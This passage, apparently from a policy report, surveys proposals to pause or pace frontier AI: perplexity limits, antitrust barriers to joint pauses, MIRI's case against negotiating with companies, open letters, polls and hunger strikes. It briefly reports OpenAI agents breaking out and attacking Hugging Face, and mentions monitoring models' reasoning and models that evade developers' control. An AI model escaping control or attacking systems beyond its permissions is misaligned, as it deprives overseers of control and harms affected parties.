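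A limit on perplexity would account for better algorithms, which a limit on computing power does not. But perplexity measures only what a model learned in pre-training. Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older, because most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable. Companies also test on different data. OpenAI used a fixed sample of its own internal code, so a rival cannot directly compare its score with OpenAI's.

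Pachocki gave no number for the first limit and no date for it to take effect. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), he suggested that companies might cross the limit once they had a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning, but he did not say how to measure success or who would verify it. Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) found no signed agreement and no public reply from other companies a day later.

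Altman and Brockman took the idea further on 30 November by proposing limits on superintelligence. OpenAI argues that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if nobody could understand it. OpenAI would therefore raise the limits as people's own abilities grow, as well as when safety techniques improve. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. For the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on whether people can monitor the model.

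OpenAI added that it would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and it wants every frontier company to make the same commitment. As written, the commitment requires nothing of anyone today, because each company would judge for itself whether it was about to lose control. OpenAI's leaders had already suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* in 2023 that developers could agree to cap how fast frontier AI improved each year. OpenAI has since published data that could help set a limit, but it still has no partner for such an agreement.

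### Does competition law forbid a joint pause?

A joint pause would be legally risky under American competition law, though not clearly illegal. The Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose, and judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead (2026) writes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that a pact to stop developing certain models could look like an agreement to restrict output, a classic violation. He considers it a hard case whose outcome would depend on the details.

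A company that stops on its own is in a much safer legal position because it has made no agreement. Felstead illustrates the difference with OpenAI's charter, in which the company promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that is close to building human-level AI. Ending the competition would probably be lawful by itself, but the other project would have to accept the help, and a court might treat that as an agreement. Two companies that exchanged promises to pause would run a similar risk.

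Even a small chance of losing in court may deter companies with so much to lose from cooperating on safety. They have worried about this for years. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes Anthropic asking regulators in 2024 for guidance on what safety cooperation the law allows. That December, the government made the law less clear by withdrawing its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

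Companies that wanted a joint pause could ask the Justice Department to review their plan before they signed it. Congress could also amend the law that protects joint research, which excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead suggests an exception for temporary restrictions tied to a specific danger. Alternatively, Congress could order every company to stop, and the companies would not need an agreement.

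## Does negotiating with the companies legitimise them?

Conditional promises, joint pauses and embedded evaluators all depend on the companies' cooperation. Some people who want a halt think governments and campaigners should not seek that cooperation, because doing so would give the companies power over their own regulation and make dangerous work look respectable. Others think nobody can slow AI down without help from the people who build it.

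### MIRI's advice to governments

*Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, by researchers at MIRI, sets out the case against negotiating with AI companies, though it only "somewhat" cautions officials against such talks. It was published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI.

A plan that needs a company's consent gives that company a veto. MIRI doesn't consider something a plan if Altman, the head of Google or the people behind DeepSeek could stop it by refusing. The problem gets worse with more companies. If a voluntary halt needed five of them, and each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, all five would agree only about a third of the time. Real companies would influence each other, so the odds might be better, but one refusal would still stop the plan. A government that uses its legal powers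 doesn't need the companies' consent. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

MIRI also accepts the replacement argument, and concludes that company heads have little power to stop the race. This is a good reason not to rely on persuading one executive, but a weaker reason to refuse a deal that binds every developer at once, because no developer would be left to continue the race.

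MIRI's harshest claim is that the heads of the top companies do not seem honest or rule-abiding enough to make deals with. It bases this on public reports and private dealings but gives no specific examples. By contrast, Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thinks Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark are sincere about the dangers. But sincere people can still break promises when keeping them becomes expensive, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before competition forced it to.

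MIRI makes a small exception for Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind. If officials really need a company head's input, it considers him probably the "least bad option", because he is the only one it has seen consistently keep his word and he seems to have made fewer destructive decisions. MIRI has low confidence in this recommendation and means it only in comparison with the other company heads. It has also heard from people who say they were so scared of Hassabis that they had to start rival companies, and it accepts that they may know something it doesn't.

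MIRI would rather have officials consult independent researchers, outside scientists and business leaders with no stake in AI, as well as experts on chips, data centres and monitoring foreign governments. These advisers suit the parts of its draft treaty that depend on counting chips, but they are less suited to the research ban, because judging whether a new training method is dangerous takes people who know how frontier companies train their models. Former employees such as Kokotajlo could help, but their knowledge soon goes out of date.

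### How cooperation might make the race respectable

Most of MIRI's reasons would apply even if nobody cared about the companies' reputations. The legitimacy argument is that treating developers as partners makes building superintelligence look acceptable, lets them write the rules, and draws talented people to work for them.

*A plea for having the courage* urges people who fear AI to stigmatise those who build it, including the companies' safety staff, whose work it calls "performative safety-washing and PR". It says friendship makes campaigners reluctant to do this, because many of them share interests, and sometimes homes, with people at the companies.

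Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, worries about what he calls "opposition-capture". In a comment quoted in *AI 161 Part 2*, he says companies may do genuinely good things in exchange for immunity from critics. Campaigners could then lose their independence even if everyone acted in good faith.

Voluntary safety policies may have a similar effect on legislators, because a detailed policy can suggest that the industry has the problem under control. If legislators do act, they may start from the companies' own rules, which are unlikely to include any the companies would find unacceptable. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) goes further and argues that companies use "AI safety" to resist oversight.

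It is hard to say how large these effects are. Years of friendly meetings in Washington did not stop many voters from turning against the companies' data centres in 2026. But legislators may be easier to impress than voters, because they rely more on experts and meet the companies' lobbyists more often.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's October draft of a federal bill is the best evidence on who writes the rules. The company has long argued that leading the field gives it a say in policy, which it can use to press for rules strong enough to prevent a catastrophe. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thinks the draft makes that claim unconvincing.

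Under the draft, officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Only risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' control would count, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court, which would consider the harm that blocking the model might do to the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking it. Outside evaluators could certify themselves, so Bullock expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

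Hashim compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. He finds Anthropic's draft much weaker overall, though better on security and on AI that automates research. The Straits Times reports that Bullock also called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier companies had done. The draft was therefore a weak safety law, though strong for an industry proposal, much as one would expect when a company writes its own rules.

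OpenAI's proposal earlier in the year had a similar bias. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the proposal gave far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how to measure danger or who would assess it.

Critics of Anthropic's draft got some results. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Six weeks later, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. Public criticism probably helped, although Anthropic had already said in June that states should keep full authority unless a strong federal law existed.

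Refusing to negotiate with the companies would not have stopped them from trying to write the rules, because any company can write a bill and send it to Congress. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Officials who want to keep companies from writing the rules have to limit lobbying too, or at least make it public.

Other opponents of regulation share Le Pogam's worry about rules that shut out competitors. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Anthropic to drug makers who design an approval process so expensive that no cheap generic can pass it. A law could shut out competitors and still be too weak to prevent a disaster.

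A company's respectability may also persuade talented people to join it. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, has listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic among its handpicked ways to tackle the world's most pressing problems. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio gave the opposite advice in Transformer, the newsletter that published Hashim's article. The headline quoted him as saying, "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies."

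### The race to the top

Amodei thinks a careful company at the frontier can improve all the others, which he calls the "Race to the Top". By this he means that Anthropic adopts a responsible practice that attracts staff, customers or good publicity, and its competitors copy the practice to avoid losing out. He insists that the term does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

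As evidence, he says that he asks candidates who join Anthropic because of such a practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice.

This is plausible, because good AI researchers are scarce and companies compete hard for them. But it is Amodei's own account, he gives no count of cases, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. Mowshowitz likes the method but suspects that some candidates name the practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how much recruits care about it.

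The race to the top also works much better for some practices than for others. A company can copy a safety test or a published risk report without losing much. It has little reason to copy a halt in development, because it would lose more customers and staff than it could win by looking responsible. The method could therefore make the industry more careful without getting it to stop.

Amodei's method works best if Anthropic is the leading company, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would have been 20% without Anthropic, and the faster race raises it to 25% by leaving less time for safety research. Better practices would then have to cut the risk by a fifth just to bring it back to 20%. Nobody knows the real numbers. Mowshowitz thinks the harm outweighs the benefit because he considers even the best practices Anthropic can offer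 woefully inadequate.

The theory implies that if campaigners stigmatised all the companies equally, none would gain a better reputation by being more careful. But campaigners could condemn the whole project and still say which companies behave worst.

### Access to the companies

Outsiders learn a lot from companies that cooperate. METR could describe how OpenAI's agents organised their attack on Hugging Face only because it had access to the evidence. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests models under voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. Officials who refused to deal with the companies would lose much of this information until they could demand it by law.

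But the companies can end voluntary access whenever they like. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but doubts that embedded evaluators will do much to restrain his company. Karpf replies that the bank supervisors Amodei cites as a model are there because the government requires them, and that banks take them seriously because of the threat of heavy fines.

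Karpf also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator who does similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply to Anthropic, and might avoid annoying a future employer. An evaluator with a matching salary would probably depend on funders who are invested in the company. He compares this to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's misleading accounts while earning large fees from the company. Public funding and a ban on evaluators moving straight to the company would reduce the problem, but both require the government to act.

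### Why not treat them like oil companies?

People who fear AI often work for the companies that build it, go to the same parties as their staff, and sometimes invest in these companies. Environmentalists do not usually treat oil companies this way, so critics ask why AI should be different.

Defenders of cooperation reply that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were all founded partly by people who worried about uncontrolled AI. These companies care more than most about what safety advocates think, so public shaming would hurt them most and could let developers who care less take the lead. The companies also employ many safety researchers and give them the newest models to study. If campaigners attacked AI research as a whole, researchers with no strong opinion about safety might see them as a hostile faction, much as Texas oil workers see environmentalists.

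These are good reasons not to single out the most careful company, but much weaker reasons to oppose a law or treaty that stops every company, because then no careless rival could take the lead. The companies' history can also support the other side, since people who feared a race have twice added a competitor to it. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to be even more careful.

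The risk of alienating researchers is harder to dismiss, because a halt would need their help. MIRI expects whistleblowers and interviews to reveal secret research, and researchers may be less willing to report a colleague to a movement that despises them both.

### Safety staff who want a ban

Some people inside the companies want AI development to stop. In a 2025 post, Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau asked safety-minded employees who feel this way to say so publicly, and several did. One Anthropic employee, who works on making models more capable, was about 70% confident that a global moratorium lasting decades would be substantially better than the present course. The employee still thought the job did more good than harm, because it gave Anthropic more influence, but would probably quit if large numbers of people at rival companies felt the same way, much as the companies promise to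 stop if others do.

A safety researcher at Google DeepMind disagreed with the request. The researcher thought a ban was politically infeasible, so publicly supporting one would either go unnoticed or annoy senior managers, who might then see safety staff as troublemakers and listen to them less. The researcher thought internal memos were a better way to change minds, and would have been shocked if more than 50 of the company's thousands of employees had joined a call to shut everything down.

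Those who want staff to speak out reply that politicians notice what staff leave out. If an expert says only that AI carries serious risks, a politician might take it as a request for a research grant, but would be much less likely to misunderstand "please stop all of us, including me". The same people also doubt that staff can have much influence over a company that would punish them for saying this.

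Many employees have since signed the letter on pacing, but it did not ask for a ban, and nobody knows how many of them want one. People also stay quiet for reasons other than their employers. According to *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, some researchers refused to sign a statement for a ban even though they agreed with it, and most of those asked worked outside the frontier companies.

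Insiders may also limit their demands to what they think they can get. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had focused on measures such as transparency laws and chip controls. He conceded that these "are not enough", but said they had felt like all that was possible. He now asks for more because, he says, recent models have made the dangers undeniable. By his account, the politics changed because of the technology, not because of patient work inside the system or protest outside it.

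### The tobacco rule

The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty is a precedent for protecting policy from the industry it governs. Article 5.3, in force since 2005, requires members to protect their tobacco policies from "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Members unanimously adopted guidelines for following it in 2008, according to *Norms, rules and policy tools*. Ralston, Bialous and Collin (2022) count eight recommendations with 34 parts in them, in *Firm foundation or neglected cornerstone?*.

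The guidelines allow governments to meet tobacco companies, but recommend doing so openly and only when regulation strictly requires it. They also recommend refusing partnerships with the industry, voluntary codes offered in place of law, and industry-drafted legislation.

Few governments have followed this advice closely. *Impact of the WHO FCTC over the first decade* finds that no country had fully implemented Article 5.3 and that industry interference was still the biggest obstacle to the treaty. Tobacco companies kept using front groups, charitable projects and partnerships with governments. In *Implementing the World Health Organization*, Bhojani, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) surveyed officials and campaigners in 17 Indian states with policies based on the article, and describe its implementation in India as "far from desired".

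Some evidence suggests that limiting contact with the tobacco industry helps. Assunta and Dorotheo (2015), in *SEATCA Tobacco Industry Interference Index*, scored seven Southeast Asian countries and found that tobacco companies had more influence over policy where officials had more unnecessary contact with them. Brunei had the least interference, Thailand had the second least, and Indonesia, which had not joined the tobacco control treaty, had the most. Charoenca, Mock and colleagues (2012), in *Success Counteracting Tobacco Company Interference in Thailand*, present Thailand as a model for poorer countries.

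Data from seven countries can't show, though, whether contact gives companies influence or governments that already favour the industry meet it more often. The evidence that tobacco companies weaken health policy is stronger. *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making?* cites studies of the companies' own documents, which show that they successfully delayed and prevented new measures for decades. The case for limiting their influence is therefore good, but nobody has shown that a treaty clause can do it reliably.

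AI companies use some of the same methods as tobacco companies. The White House accord is a voluntary agreement that could take the place of a law, and Anthropic's October draft is legislation written by the industry. An AI version of the guidelines would recommend that governments refuse both.

The tobacco and AI industries also differ greatly. *Impact of implementation of the WHO FCTC on the tobacco industry's behaviour* (Bialous, 2019) describes an industry that has for decades opposed any measure to regulate its products. Amodei, by contrast, has asked for officials to have the power to block his company's products. Health ministries can establish that smoking kills without a cigarette maker's help, but much of the expertise on frontier models is inside the AI companies. The guidelines are also based on the idea that the interests of tobacco companies and public health can never be reconciled,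 whereas AI has many valuable uses.

People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone can reasonably say the same of companies trying to build it. A government that took this view could still work with those companies on medical AI, but it would have trouble keeping the two relationships apart.

### Consulting, bargaining and vetoes

People who argue about "negotiating" with the companies often mean different things by it:

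| Form of contact | Who decides | Example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | The government | Officials ask engineers how to detect a training run | One-sided advice |
| Bargaining | Both sides | Companies promise audits in the White House accord | Broken promises, or a weaker law |
| Veto | Any company that refuses | A halt that starts only if every company agrees | No halt |

MIRI's argument against giving companies a veto is convincing if the aim is a halt, because a company that profits from the race should not be able to block a halt. The argument doesn't rule out asking that company's engineers how their data centres work. Their advice may be biased, but officials can reduce the bias by publishing the advice, checking it with people who have no stake, and requiring companies by law to hand over the evidence.

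The value of access is a reason to consult the companies, but not to let them decide. The race to the top works through recruits, customers and publicity, so it does not require governments to negotiate. The fear of losing allies inside the companies is mostly about how campaigners treat people, and a legislator can vote for a ban without insulting the safety researchers who would lose their jobs.

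The arguments about dishonesty and legitimacy apply most strongly to bargaining. A public agreement makes both sides look responsible, and the government may get only promises in return. But bargaining can work when refusing would leave a company worse off. DuPont accepted limits on CFCs when it faced regulation anyway, and animal-welfare groups negotiate with companies while campaigning against them. A government could pass a law that gave AI companies a year to agree on common limits and imposed stricter ones if they failed. Congress had passed no such law by December 2026.

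## What have open letters, polls and staff petitions changed?

Four public statements about the dangers of AI have received the most attention since 2023. There is no good evidence that any of them made a frontier company stop its work. They did more to change how executives and politicians talk about the danger. Polls suggest most Americans now think AI is moving too fast.

### Three statements by nonprofits

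In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every lab to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of models stronger than GPT-4. More than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed it, according to Nautilus. If the labs refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. No lab announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5, and in May Google announced that it was training Gemini. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched his own AI company in July.

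At the end of May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. It was addressed to nobody and included no specific request, so Altman, Amodei and Hassabis could all sign it without changing their plans.

More followed from the one-sentence statement than from the letter. In November 2023 Britain held the first international summit on AI safety, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Several companies also agreed to let governments test models before release, which changed what they did but was far from a halt. The statement probably made it easier for ministers to talk about extinction. But Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had discussed existential threats with the same three executives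 six days before the statement appeared, so he might well have held the summit without it.

The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 went much further, calling for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was scientific consensus and public support for going ahead. The signatories included religious leaders and political figures from left and right, and the Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. None of the three executives signed. Eleven months later, Sanders and Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence. The statement may have shown Sanders and Casar that the demand had respectable backers, but by then OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face, which gave them a more immediate reason to act.

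### The letter from the companies' own staff

Employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. They asked the US government to back international work on tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By late that day 1,134 people had signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list of signatories. The total had reached 1,386 by 6 October, so more than four-fifths of the signatures had come by the end of the first day.

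Most staff did not sign. Andrew Trask compared the list of signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn and found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Senior people were much better represented. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer. Staff petitions are usually addressed to managers, but this one was addressed to the government and some managers signed it.

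Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, which did not commit them to anything. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI said the world might one day need to slow AI down, and that it would "hope to contribute to work led by the U.S. government". Neither company gave a date, a budget, a limit on training or a condition under which it would slow down. OpenAI's wording also left it to the government to act first.

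The federal government did very little. Trump dismissed the industry's warnings in September as exaggerated, and the White House science adviser, David Sacks, told the companies they were free to slow down on their own, according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026). The new dialogue with China included no promise to develop tools for slowing AI. The lead sponsors of three state AI laws also put the responsibility on the companies. Their letter of 4 September, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), urged the companies to coordinate and called this probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. But the staff had written to the government because they thought the companies could not do this alone.

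The letter did help to spread the word "pacing". Within two months the state legislators, Amodei, Altman and the UN secretary-general were all using it. Executives may have found it easier to accept than "pause" because it commits them to less. Altman has since stressed that pacing does not mean stopping.

The letter's effect on what the companies did is harder to show. OpenAI's summer pause followed the break-in, and Axios reports that Altman said in an interview that the incident had forced it. Mowshowitz was already referring to that interview the day after the letter appeared, so the letter almost certainly didn't cause the pause. The letter is more likely to have influenced both companies' promise in September to accept embedded evaluators, since Amodei announced them in an essay whose title echoed the letter's. But he had signed the letter himself, and he might have made the promise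 without it.

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks the letter is too soft. He objects to its opening, which says AI could create a far better future but that this is not guaranteed. He argues that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapsing, officials would close it at once, and nobody would begin by praising the better commutes it might bring. He also complains that the phrase "emerging risks" could mean today's security breaches or the end of humanity, depending on the reader.

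Mowshowitz agrees that the vagueness was deliberate, and defends it as necessary to get so many important signatures. The signatories disagree about what should happen. One OpenAI employee who signed is "not in favor of stopping", while another, Micah Carroll, wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A letter demanding either would have lost some signatories. Politicians therefore learned that many insiders were worried, but not how many would support a halt.

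Resigning is a clearer signal than signing a petition because the employee gives up a job. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pre-training at OpenAI and Anthropic, quit in September and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals, but feared that the pressure of a race leads teams to skip oversight steps. He also described colleagues who shared his worries and had come to accept the race as a given.

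| Text | Addressee | Signatories | Change in what leaders said | Change in what companies did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause, March 2023 | AI labs, then governments | Over 1,000 at first | More public debate about risk | No pause |
| Extinction risk, May 2023 | Nobody in particular | Researchers and company heads | Ministers discussed catastrophe more openly | Perhaps some government testing |
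| Ban on superintelligence, October 2025 | Nobody in particular | Over 50,000 | Perhaps encouraged a bill in Congress | None known |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US government | 1,386 company staff | "Pacing" became a common term | Perhaps embedded evaluators |

### Slow down, pause or ban?

The Associated Press and the research centre NORC polled American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% called the speed of AI development "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Pointer's *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (2026) reports that 76% of Democrats answered "too fast", as did 54% of Republicans, a majority of Trump's own party.

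Pointer also writes that 70% of people under 30 think the technology "should be slowed", but the question was whether development is too fast. Someone could say yes and still oppose a law to slow it, perhaps because they distrust the government or fear China more. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September poll that came closer to asking what people want done. That poll found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

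Earlier polls asked about a pause or a ban. In April 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities found that about half of American adults supported a pause on AI research and about a quarter opposed it. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute poll of about 2,000 adults, 64% said that nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. The institute was campaigning for a ban, and the 64% combines supporters of a temporary ban with supporters of a permanent one. Still, the result is compatible with the CBS result, because people can want to keep improving today's AI and also forbid something far more powerful. The polls are evidence of broad support for a slowdown and for a ban on superintelligence alone, but not for MIRI's much wider halt.

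The polls are weaker evidence of how many people would vote on the issue. In the September AP-NORC poll, about 80% of adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. But these questions compare aims for AI policy, and do not show whether AI matters more to voters than prices or health care. Many voters may also worry more about jobs than extinction. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told reporters that his biggest worry about AI was self-driving trucks.

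Neither party has won much trust on AI. According to Pointer, 23% of adults think the Democrats would handle it better and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trust neither. The Los Angeles Times reports that 67% disapprove of Trump's handling of AI. Similarly, *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) finds that nearly eight in ten Americans call regulation urgent, but there is little agreement on who should write it. A politician could therefore gain votes by promising to control AI, but a law on jobs or data centres could probably win those votes without addressing the race to superintelligence.

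### Waiting for 100,000 marchers

Supporters of a treaty banning superintelligence have tried to show that some people care enough to travel to march for one. On the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, visitors can pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 people make the same pledge. According to the pledge page, *March to Stop Superintelligence*, large marches can be very powerful but small ones "can send the wrong message". The organisers will set a date once they have 100,000 pledges, normally with at least a month's notice, and will try something else if they never reach that number.

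The condition protects each person from travelling to a march that few others attend, much as a conditional commitment protects a company from stopping alone. In *Conditional Kickstarter for the "Don't Build It" March* (2026), Raemon, the forum user who designed the pledge page, says the number is high partly because a crowd that size would show officials who spoke out about extinction that they represented many voters. Raemon also expects a march of 10,000 to take about as much work as one of 100,000, and does not want to ask famous supporters for the same favour twice.

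One reader wanted to start with 10,000 people in San Francisco instead, because marches can grow, as they did in Moscow in 2011. Raemon replied that even the first big Moscow rally drew at least 50,000. Another reader pledged but doubted the page's claim that any superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, and suspected the wording would put off others who favoured a ban. Raemon thinks a march this large would need a broader message and expects the slogans to change. One alternative was "Build an Off Switch", which is close to what the companies' staff later asked for.

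The number of pledges rose from 711 early in 2026 to 1,056 on 31 May, about 1% of the target. Another 1,896 people had asked for news of the march. At roughly 100 new pledges a month, the organisers would need about 80 years to meet the target. Interest may have grown since OpenAI's agents broke out, which happened after these figures were recorded, but the organisers would need to reach far beyond the book's readers.

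Two campaigns launched in the autumn aim at that larger public. Team Human, a group of YouTube creators, is collecting signatures for what its *Keep Humans in Control of AI* calls "a global slowdown through international agreements". The Center for AI Safety has promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The creators have more than 300 million subscriptions between them, but that figure is not a count of individual people or signatures, according to Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026).

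MIRI launched an advertising campaign in November, with a video meant for cinemas. In *rcc's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, rcc (2026) doubts that the video will persuade newcomers, because it neither defines superintelligence nor explains why it would kill anyone. rcc adds that viewers might confuse the word with Trump's broader term, "super intelligence". Another user replied that plenty of people already distrust the AI companies and have heard the idea that AI could kill everyone.

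### Landemore's alternative to slogans

Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue in the Noema essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that slogans will not slow AI. They write that even if every company head agreed to pace development, Washington and Beijing would each still fear that restraint would give the other an advantage.

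They think the race is less like a prisoner's dilemma than a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Each hunter prefers a share of the stag and leaves only if they expect the others to, so the hunters need assurance that the others will stay rather than force. The game used earlier for the United States and China is a stag hunt only if both governments put the chance of catastrophe above 3.6%. If either puts it lower, assurance would not help.

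Landemore and Tang think assurance requires verification and a witness that every side believes. They doubt that evaluators brought in by the companies to judge models against the companies' own limits could reassure a rival government. They propose a citizens' assembly that would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of both the companies and national governments. Such assemblies usually bring together ordinary people, chosen by lottery, to hear from experts, debate and make recommendations.

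In August, Landemore had described a way to build up to a global assembly on what AI should be for, though not on how fast it should develop. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* suggests starting with a consultation, held through chatbots such as ChatGPT, that could produce draft principles within months. People would then debate the draft online, and local and national assemblies would feed into a global one that could approve, amend or replace it. Meta has tried something similar on a small scale, with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussing harassment in virtual reality.

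The first stage of Landemore's proposal would depend on the companies whose power she wants to check. She concedes that chatbot users may not represent humanity and that the models are biased, which is why she wants people to revise the result. She doesn't expect it to be legally binding, and compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments damage their reputations by ignoring.

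A citizens' assembly would suit some questions about a halt better than others. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are good at judging what a society values and how much risk it will accept, which does not ordinarily require diagnosing a technical incident. Members could say what chance of catastrophe would justify a halt, and perhaps when to end one, but they would need inspectors to tell them whether anyone was violating it.

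Critics also question whether an assembly would be democratic. The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?*, a review of Landemore's book *Politics Without Politicians*, accuses her of trying to rescue democracy by "wringing the democracy out of it". Voters cannot remove assembly members chosen by lottery, though they cannot remove the heads of AI companies either.

Governments can also ignore an assembly. France's citizens' convention on climate turned a national emissions target into detailed proposals, many of which the government later dropped or weakened. A global assembly on AI would have even less power over Trump, who rejects international governance of the technology.

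## What have protests, hunger strikes and blockades achieved?

There is no evidence that any protest up to December 2026 made a frontier company stop or slow its work. Protesters have won some press coverage, and the head of Google DeepMind has said something close to what they wanted to hear. Protests have grown from a few dozen people to a few hundred, which is still tiny compared with the number of people who tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast.

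### PauseAI and Stop AI

PauseAI keeps to lawful protest, while Stop AI blocks doors and accepts arrest. They also disagree about how long a stop should last. In the interview *Day 16 Hunger Strike*, Guido Reichstadter, a Stop AI activist, says that his group considers superintelligence too dangerous ever to build, whereas PauseAI would allow it once it was safe. For now the two groups want much the same thing from the companies, but their demands would differ if a company convinced most scientists that it had found a safe method.

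Reichstadter's model is the American civil rights movement. He points to the Birmingham campaign of 1963, when, by his figure, police arrested 5,000 schoolchildren. He thinks the arrests changed how the whole country saw segregation and led directly to the Civil Rights Act. Stop AI's protests have led to far fewer arrests.

### Three hunger strikes

Reichstadter ate his last meal on 31 August 2025 and set up a folding chair outside Anthropic's San Francisco office the next day. He took only water, vitamins and electrolytes. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*, he wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives by developing AI and to use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations. He also wanted Amodei to explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. He left a letter with the lobby's security guard asking Amodei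 for a meeting, and planned to fast until he got one. Almost two weeks later, Anthropic had not publicly responded. Reichstadter was still fasting on day 16.

Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher who now makes films about it, began fasting outside Google DeepMind's London office on 5 September. Denys Sheremet joined him two days later. Sheremet had dropped out of a master's degree in AI because he had decided the main problem was the race between companies rather than anything technical.

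Trazzi asked for much less than Reichstadter did. He wanted Demis Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would halt frontier development if all the other major companies in the West and China did the same. Trazzi said he had looked for something Hassabis "might actually do, or agree to, in the next couple of weeks" (Waite, 2025, *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’*). He stopped after about a week, when he fainted and two doctors advised him to eat. Sheremet was still fasting two days later.

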